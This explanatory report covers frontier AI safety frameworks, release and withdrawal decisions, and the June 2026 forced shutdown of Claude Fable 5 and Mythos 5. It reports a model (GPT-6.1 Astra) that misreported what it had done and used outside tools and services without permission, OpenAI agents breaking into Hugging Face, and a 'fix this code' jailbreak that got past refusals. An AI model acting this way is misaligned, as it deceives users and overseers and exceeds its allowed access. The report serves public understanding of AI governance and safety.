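# Safety frameworks and release decisions at frontier AI labs when outsiders can force a model's withdrawal

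## What it means to release a model and to withdraw it

On June 9, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer protections, to a small group of vetted organisations. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic switched them off for every customer. *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Next Web, 2026) described this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline. Fable 5 came back on July 1.

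Both were frontier models, which were among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A lab that builds such a model decides on its release under a safety framework, a policy the lab writes and publishes on how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to develop and release a model. The release decision determines whether the model becomes available, to whom, and with which protections against misuse. Governments, courts, investors and the cloud companies that offer a model can delay a release or reverse one. A withdrawal is forced when an outside party orders the removal of a released model or leaves the lab no practical alternative.

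### How a model reaches its users

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until someone runs it on suitable computers. A lab can host the model, which means keeping the file and letting customers send the model requests over the internet, or it can make the model open-weight by publishing the file for anyone to download.

Anthropic hosts its models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists several ways people reach them. They can use Anthropic's own apps, such as the chat service Claude.ai and the programming tool Claude Code. They can also use the Claude Platform, which includes a programming interface through which a customer's software sends requests and receives answers. The cloud platforms AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry offer Fable 5 alongside their other computing services. At launch, AWS (2026) announced two routes of its own: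 Amazon Bedrock, which keeps customers' data inside AWS's infrastructure, and Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and AWS bills for. Other companies build the model into their products, as GitHub (2026) did when it added Fable 5 to its coding assistant, Copilot, on launch day.

Access to a released model can end within an evening. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter ordering the suspension arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on June 12. About four hours later, at 9:26pm, AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) records the notice and its time. GitHub suspended Fable 5 in Copilot the same day. Vercel, whose AI Gateway passes developers' requests on to various models, told customers in *Claude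 Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" access would return. Anthropic and its partners could cut off access this quickly because no customer held a copy of the model, and every request had to go to a server that one of them controlled.

A lab that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, lists what the host of a model can do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it, strip out its safety training and pass on the result without the developer knowing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases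 "one-directional" because a lab can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. If the developer later issues a corrected version, it protects only the people who choose to install it.

Tse and colleagues, of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The permanence of an open-weight release also benefits honest users. A bank with its own copy of a model, for example, can keep using it even if outsiders force the developer to withdraw it.

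But because open weights cannot be recalled once published, developers must decide before publication whether a model is safe enough to release. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set the capability levels that trigger precautions lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The problem also extends to highly capable models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025. On tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model.

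### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use. These include refusals trained into the model, access rules, monitoring of use, and classifiers. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests to the main model, or the main model's outputs, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the fallback model, the older Claude Opus 4.8.

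Making a classifier stricter stops more harmful requests but also blocks more ordinary work. Anthropic chose a strict setting for Fable 5, with a wide "safety margin" of probably innocent requests that the classifiers block. The company knew that users would find this frustrating, and it says many complained.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and some jailbreaks give an attacker far more than others. Anthropic treats one as minor if it reaches only into the safety margin, because the answer the user gets was very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful tasks, and labs fear this kind most. At the end of June Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it had conceded that someone probably would in time.

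No lab has a safeguard that always holds. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers respond by layering safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth. An attacker who gets past the trained refusals still has to get past the classifiers, and monitoring may still detect one who gets past both. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' prompts and outputs for up to 30 days because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests.

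A lab that hosts its model can repair the model's defences for every user at once by training a better classifier, without changing the model itself. So a lab that learns of a jailbreak in a hosted model has options between doing nothing and withdrawing the model.

### From delay to recall

News reports often say that a lab has "pulled" a model, which can refer to quite different steps. The mildest is a delay before release, which takes away nothing that people already use. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed an open-weight model that it had planned to launch the following week, because it wanted to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). His colleague Aidan Clark likewise said that the model "can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*,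 2025).

In a staged release, the lab makes a model available to a small group first and to others later. Mythos 5 came back this way. The US government approved its return to a set of US organisations on June 26, and Anthropic said it was working with officials to extend access to its other partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. A lab can also restrict a model to some users without promising to extend access later, which can look identical on the first day. When Mythos 5 launched on June 9, AWS offered it only to a small group of customers who already had its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, while everyone else got Fable 5.

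A rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one, so users keep the service and lose only the update. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025.

Withdrawal and recall go further, and both have legal meanings in the European Union. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which gives the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines withdrawal as any measure meant to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure meant to bring back, take out of service or disable a system that deployers already have. A deployer is any person or body that uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

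When a lab shuts off access to a hosted model, it withdraws and recalls the model at once, because it stops new supply and disables existing use. The events of June 12 therefore fit both definitions, and when Anthropic protested against "recalling a commercial model", it used the word in something close to its European sense. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw it by taking down the download page, but has no means of recalling it.

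Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, such as chatbots, whereas Fable 5 is a general-purpose model on which many systems can run. Yet *Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", so the legislators evidently meant both ideas to apply to models too.

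### Who decides on a withdrawal

A lab can withdraw a model because it thinks it should, because a binding order requires it to, or because someone applies pressure that it could lawfully resist. Two older cases help show how well these distinctions work.

OpenAI itself chose to roll back a GPT-4o update in April 2025. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed this to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of its expert testers had felt before launch that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its measurements looked good and the small number of users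 who had tried the update liked it. On Sunday night the company adjusted the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account mentions no order or demand from any authority. User feedback was among the signals the company was watching, but users could not force it to act. A lab can decide for itself to withdraw a model even when outsiders supply the evidence.

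Italy's case against ChatGPT began on March 30, 2023, when the Garante, the country's data protection authority, imposed an urgent temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy through ChatGPT. Liguori and Foco (2023) set out the Garante's findings in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*: OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected, had no legal basis for training on that data, processed personal data inaccurately, and did not check users' ages. The limit on processing took effect as soon as OpenAI received the order, and OpenAI complied by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy.

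Within two weeks, the Garante set seven conditions for suspending the limit in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and gave OpenAI until April 30 to meet them. They included a public notice about the use of personal data in training, a tool for objecting to that use, and an age gate for users in Italy. OpenAI had until the end of May to present a plan for stronger age verification. It could also challenge the decision in court. ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28. Years later, a Rome court annulled a different Garante decision against OpenAI, from November 2024. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged infringements.

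The US directive of June 2026 covered foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Like the Italian order, it did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. OpenAI could comply with the Garante's order by blocking one country, but Anthropic wrote that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. If that is right, Anthropic could be sure of excluding every foreign national that evening only by excluding everyone. The reach of a forced withdrawal therefore depends on both the terms of the order and the lab's ability to identify the users it covers.

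Pressure is the hardest of the three to identify from outside. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 at the White House's request. A lab can legally refuse such a request, whatever consequences might follow. The public often has only the companies' own notices to go by, and these can give different reasons for the same event. On the night Fable 5 went offline, AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access. GitHub said it was following Anthropic's announcement, while Vercel said it had suspended access to comply with the US government's directive, which was addressed to Anthropic.

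## How safety frameworks decide whether a model is released

Unless an outsider intervenes, a lab uses its own safety framework to decide whether to release a model. Under their frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each name abilities that would make severe harm much more likely, test new models for them, and judge whether their safeguards are strong enough for what the tests found. The labs differ in which abilities they list and in how they divide responsibility for the decision internally.

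### What Anthropic tests for

Anthropic issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026, and was the fourth revision in just over three months. It was still the newest version listed when Anthropic (2026) updated its list of versions on December 2.

The RSP centres on a table of four capability thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The second concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of Covid-19. Anthropic thinks perhaps a few hundred specialists have the expertise such a project needs, and a model reaches the threshold if it could replace one of them on a well-funded team.

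The third threshold concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic applies the threshold to models that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and independence to commit sabotage with irreversible consequences. In the near term, Anthropic expects this danger mainly inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence on their safety.

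The fourth threshold is automated research. A lab crosses it if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress as a whole accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as double the normal rate of progress. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the normal gain is ninefold a year. Doubling the rate means making two years of gains in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. Version 3.4 adds that steady progress does not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

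Anthropic has already declared this threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing to investors dated November 10, 2026, in which the company based its finding on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document on testing that a lab publishes with a new model), Anthropic had written that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But some of the RSP's strictest duties apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold. If the company has crossed it but no single model has, Anthropic could argue about when those duties begin.

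For each threshold, the RSP lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the first threshold, Anthropic plans to keep at least its existing protections, which include classifiers, controlled exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. It thinks every developer should make a strong argument that neither its product nor stolen weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Earlier versions of the RSP listed specific controls for future models, but Anthropic came to find such lists too rigid. It concedes that, under the new approach, developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

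None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattack, the danger behind the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Version 3.3, which was in force at the time, evidently had no threshold for cyberattack either. In its notes on that version, Anthropic (2026) mentions a revised threshold for novel weapons, a change to the rules on updates about individual models, and some new terminology, and the changelog for version 3.4 lists no deleted row.

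A Risk Report, the RSP's main safety document, must cover at least the threats in the table and can cover others. Anthropic responded to the danger by restricting access to Mythos 5, but the RSP had no threshold for that decision. In June, officials and customers could not have learned from the RSP how much hacking ability Anthropic considered too much.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Anthropic usually releases new models between reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than any whose risks the company has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis of that model when it releases it.

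These documents consist largely of argument. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the case on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists ways the case could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes, or relevant capabilities changing suddenly as models grow. Claude, the model family being assessed, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

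Anthropic's own specialists run the tests and draft the assessment. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or release plans that depend on it can go ahead. In an ordinary case, they tell the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent trust with governance powers over Anthropic, after they have made the decision.

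The procedure changes when the case for release depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other available models. Anthropic might conclude, for example, that a new model is dangerous in absolute terms but that releasing it would change little, because a competitor's model already gives attackers similar help. Anthropic would then have to compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain the benefits of release, and describe what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The Board and the LTBT would both have to approve the report explicitly.

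This is the strongest check in the RSP, but it applies only if someone judges that marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision. The RSO makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so the RSO, one of the two people whose authority the check limits, may also decide whether it applies.

Other people can object to a release but cannot stop it. At least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and are promised protection from retaliation. The LTBT can demand an external review and must approve the reviewers. Without such a demand, Anthropic must arrange a review only when a report covers highly capable models and its public version omits information readers need to judge the conclusions.

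External reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the full review finished before the Board and the LTBT consider a report, but does not yet require this. A reviewer who finds a serious error may therefore publish it after the company has acted. Unless marginal risk is central, the RSP gives no one outside the two executives a veto, apart from the Board's ordinary power over a chief executive.

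### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risks below acceptable levels. If Anthropic could not build good enough safeguards in time, it would have to stop, even if other labs went ahead.

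Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on February 24, removed the unconditional promise. The company argues that the danger to society depends on what all AI developers do. If one lab paused to work on safety while the others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. A unilateral pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

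Anthropic replaced the promise with public goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a few commitments that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will also delay until its own risk reduction at least matches theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development or deployment.

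Both conditions for a delay are hard to meet. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead. The other condition requires strong evidence about the safety work of every relevant competitor, including any that reveal little. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. In most circumstances, then, Anthropic can decide at its own discretion whether to pause.

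In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI valued the new reports for their transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. The researchers feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate replacements. Yet they thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it would not follow in practice.

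In response to the fear of a race to the bottom, Anthropic argues that its conditional commitments reward competitors for showing that they are careful, because their safety work then binds Anthropic too. The company also says it can still pause when its policy doesn't require it to. It made this explicit in version 3.1, after readers found the earlier wording unclear, and in the current text it adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside its commitments.

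In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model. Amodei wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks and was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. He called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. The headline refers to the model's release, but Anthropic had postponed its training, which delays a release only indirectly.

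The delay supports Anthropic's claim that it can act cautiously without a binding promise. It also shows what critics lost when Anthropic dropped the promise, since the company chose how long to delay and what standard would end the delay. The deeper disagreement is whether pausing makes the world safer at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a general halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A day later, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious about an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would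 resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland and Amodei both worry about a Chinese lead, and differ mainly on whether stopping first would help produce an agreement.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has one framework for its own standards and another to meet legal requirements. The older one, the Preparedness Framework, is meant to manage what OpenAI regards as the most severe risks. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, with two capability levels for each. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to harm, and it needs safeguards even during development.

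OpenAI first used the Critical rating in September 2026, when it concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release the model, with stronger safeguards. Even the framework's highest rating therefore requires safeguards but does not rule out public release.

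In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework as Astra approached the Critical threshold, and that it had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Under the 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the decision and can accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can ask for information and review decisions, and the board has explicit power to reverse them. Anthropic's policy gives its Board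 a formal vote only in marginal-risk cases. At both companies the chief executive decides first, so a board that objects has to oppose a decision its own management has already made.

OpenAI also reserved some freedom to respond to competitors well before Anthropic rewrote the RSP. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment. GovAI's concern about labs weakening their commitments therefore applies to a market in which one of the largest labs had already given itself permission to do so under certain conditions.

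The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over a model. It applies to risks where a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the 2025 Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

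Before release, OpenAI runs tests that take few resources to repeat on many models, and uses the scores as rough indicators of dangerous ability. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a new risk tier. When a score is high, OpenAI looks for further evidence from specialists who attack the model, outside consultations and more resource-intensive tests, because the score alone does not prove that the model has reached the tier. It treats a one-time test result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, since better tools or prompting may later produce stronger results from the same model. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

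In the last step, OpenAI judges the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If it considers that risk unacceptable, it does not release the model without further protection. If it considers the risk acceptable, it records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning might no longer hold. The quality of this step varies by subject. The cyber tiers describe fairly concrete abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in hardened systems without human help. For manipulation, OpenAI has set no comparable scale and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it. It also regards most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

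### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Like the other two frameworks, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties release decisions to a model's capabilities. Its September 2025 version uses "critical capability levels" for misuse in areas including weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation, and for research that could speed up AI development. The lab runs early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, the lab must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Google can make the model generally available only after an internal governance body finds the argument adequate. Anthropic and OpenAI give the formal decision to a chief executive instead, but at all three labs the decision-maker is part of the company that wants to sell the model.

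OpenAI has begun to apply the same idea earlier, during training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The paper treats full safety cases, of the kind engineers write for aviation or nuclear power, as a distant goal because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Under such a rule, a lab would have to make its first serious decision well before anyone proposed a launch date.

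### The release OpenAI stopped

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). The model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help.

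*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) gives the fullest explanation, based on a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that also attributed the decision to safety standards.

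The Preparedness Framework's main thresholds measure what a model can do, whereas these faults were in how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved. In the Frontier Governance Framework, a model reaches the second tier for loss of control if it can reliably evade detection across many kinds of test, which requires far more than misreporting its work to a user. Jain compared Astra with the previous model, and a lab can find that a model has become less reliable without finding that it has crossed any threshold.

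Capability still mattered, because a model that ignores the limits of its task is more dangerous if it can also break into well-defended systems. OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity four weeks earlier, and its plans for releasing such a model included work on alignment and monitoring. A lab could therefore reasonably demand better behaviour from a more capable model, even if its previous model had passed with a similar score.

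The case is good evidence that internal objections can stop a commercially important release only weeks before launch. Zeff called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. The case is weaker evidence about the framework itself, because the public explanation came from OpenAI and outsiders have no score or written standard to check how far the model fell short. The decision was also easier than a withdrawal would have been, because no customer had yet built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra.

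### After release

The frameworks give much less detail about models already on the market. Under RSP 3.4, Anthropic continues to analyse the risks of released models and to report on changes to its safeguards. It may pause deployment, but the policy has no procedure for withdrawing a released model. The policy does not specify who would order a withdrawal or how much notice customers would get.

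OpenAI gives more detail on incidents. Its Frontier Governance Framework describes a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which staff assess a possible incident, inform the right teams, contain the harm and look for its cause. They may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, and they report it to the authorities if the law requires it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, likewise ends with incident response and disclosure. Containing an incident could mean switching a model off, but the governance framework does not mention withdrawal.

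The same framework requires OpenAI to update its report on a model sold in the EU if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Such grounds could include a serious incident or further training that changes what the model can do. OpenAI must reassess the risk before it corrects the report. The framework does not specify whether people could keep using the model in the meantime.

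The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, requires companies that have signed it to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. If they find the risks unacceptable, or foresee that they soon will be, they must take appropriate measures, which include keeping the model off the market, restricting it, withdrawing it or recalling it, as necessary. They must also add safeguards and assess the risks again before going ahead. OpenAI's governance framework, which is its public summary for the code, repeats the rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk but omits the wording on withdrawing or recalling one.

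Even the code is worded as if the company has reached its own conclusion about the risk. A forced withdrawal can happen when the lab believes its model is safe and a government does not. Neither RSP 3.4 nor OpenAI's governance framework has a procedure for that disagreement. The RSP mentions export controls only as one reason for removing information from a public Risk Report. Under OpenAI's framework, regulators can alert the company to an incident and receive its reports, but the framework does not discuss what happens if a regulator orders a model off the market.

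A lab may have such plans elsewhere. Anthropic describes the RSP as only one part of its approach to safety and handles some legal requirements in other documents, and OpenAI keeps its incident plan in a separate document. It is also reasonable to leave the subject out of a safety framework, which exists to decide whether the lab itself considers a risk acceptable. But the RSP already has the RSO check major contracts, including deployment partnerships, against the policy, so a rule on what partners and customers should expect when access ends would fit there.

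Anthropic issued version 3.4 of its safety framework a week after Fable 5 returned, but none of the five changes listed in the changelog concerns forced withdrawal. The company revised the threshold for automated research. It also narrowed the group of employees who must receive fully unredacted Risk Reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. A report can now describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic must disclose when it removes material from the public version. Different external reviewers can examine different parts of a report, as long as at least one of them sees each part. A week is a short time to rewrite a policy, but Anthropic had not issued another version five months later.

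## The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

When the Commerce Department sent its order on June 12, Anthropic and the US government had been at odds for weeks over who could use the company's strongest models. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 American companies in Project Glasswing and then to about 40 more, so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers did. Later it sent officials a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays the Washington Post's account that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other outlets identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking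 it with China.

The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this episode, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic cut off the telecommunications company without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. If so, part of the government wanted the controls before Amazon had found anything, but the Post's story relied on anonymous sources, as Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out.

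Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### Tests before the launch

On June 2, a new executive order asked AI companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models to the government before wide release. The order gave the government no means of stopping a release, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who said officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case.

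The US government, the UK AI Security Institute (a British government body that tests AI models), several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that outsiders paid to look for jailbreaks had found no universal one in more than 1,000 hours, but that the UK institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic did not expect to prevent every universal jailbreak, but aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

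An administration official later complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had published that risk on launch day, so the two sides disagree about whether the risk was a reason to delay the release.

They also disagree about whether the government agreed to the launch. Anthropic told Axios that it had explicit approval. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it days before its release. Other sources close to the company told Politico and Axios only that the government had heard about the launch several times and had not objected. Because the executive order had created no formal approval for Anthropic to receive, the company could have believed it had permission even if officials who raised no objection believed they had approved nothing.

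### Amazon's finding reaches the White House

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Over the next two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found a way past its safeguards. The model refused to review code for security problems, but when the researchers asked it to "fix this code", it found the flaws in order to repair them. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, described the method publicly, and *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her description.

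Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the call had been scheduled for some time and was about another matter. Jassy mentioned the jailbreak, and the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

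Politico describes a more active role for the government. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who says the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. The Financial Times reports that Jassy spoke with officials on Friday, not Thursday. Amazon has said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks, but has declined to give further details. It therefore remains unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative.

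At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fox Business reported that these five companies had also found a way past the safeguards, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Officials would have had much better reason for alarm if several companies had found separate jailbreaks, but Fox Business did not name the five companies or describe their findings.

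The White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's claim. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to unnamed sources in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026). A White House official told Politico that the administration felt the NSA's answer gave it "proof".

### The hours before the order

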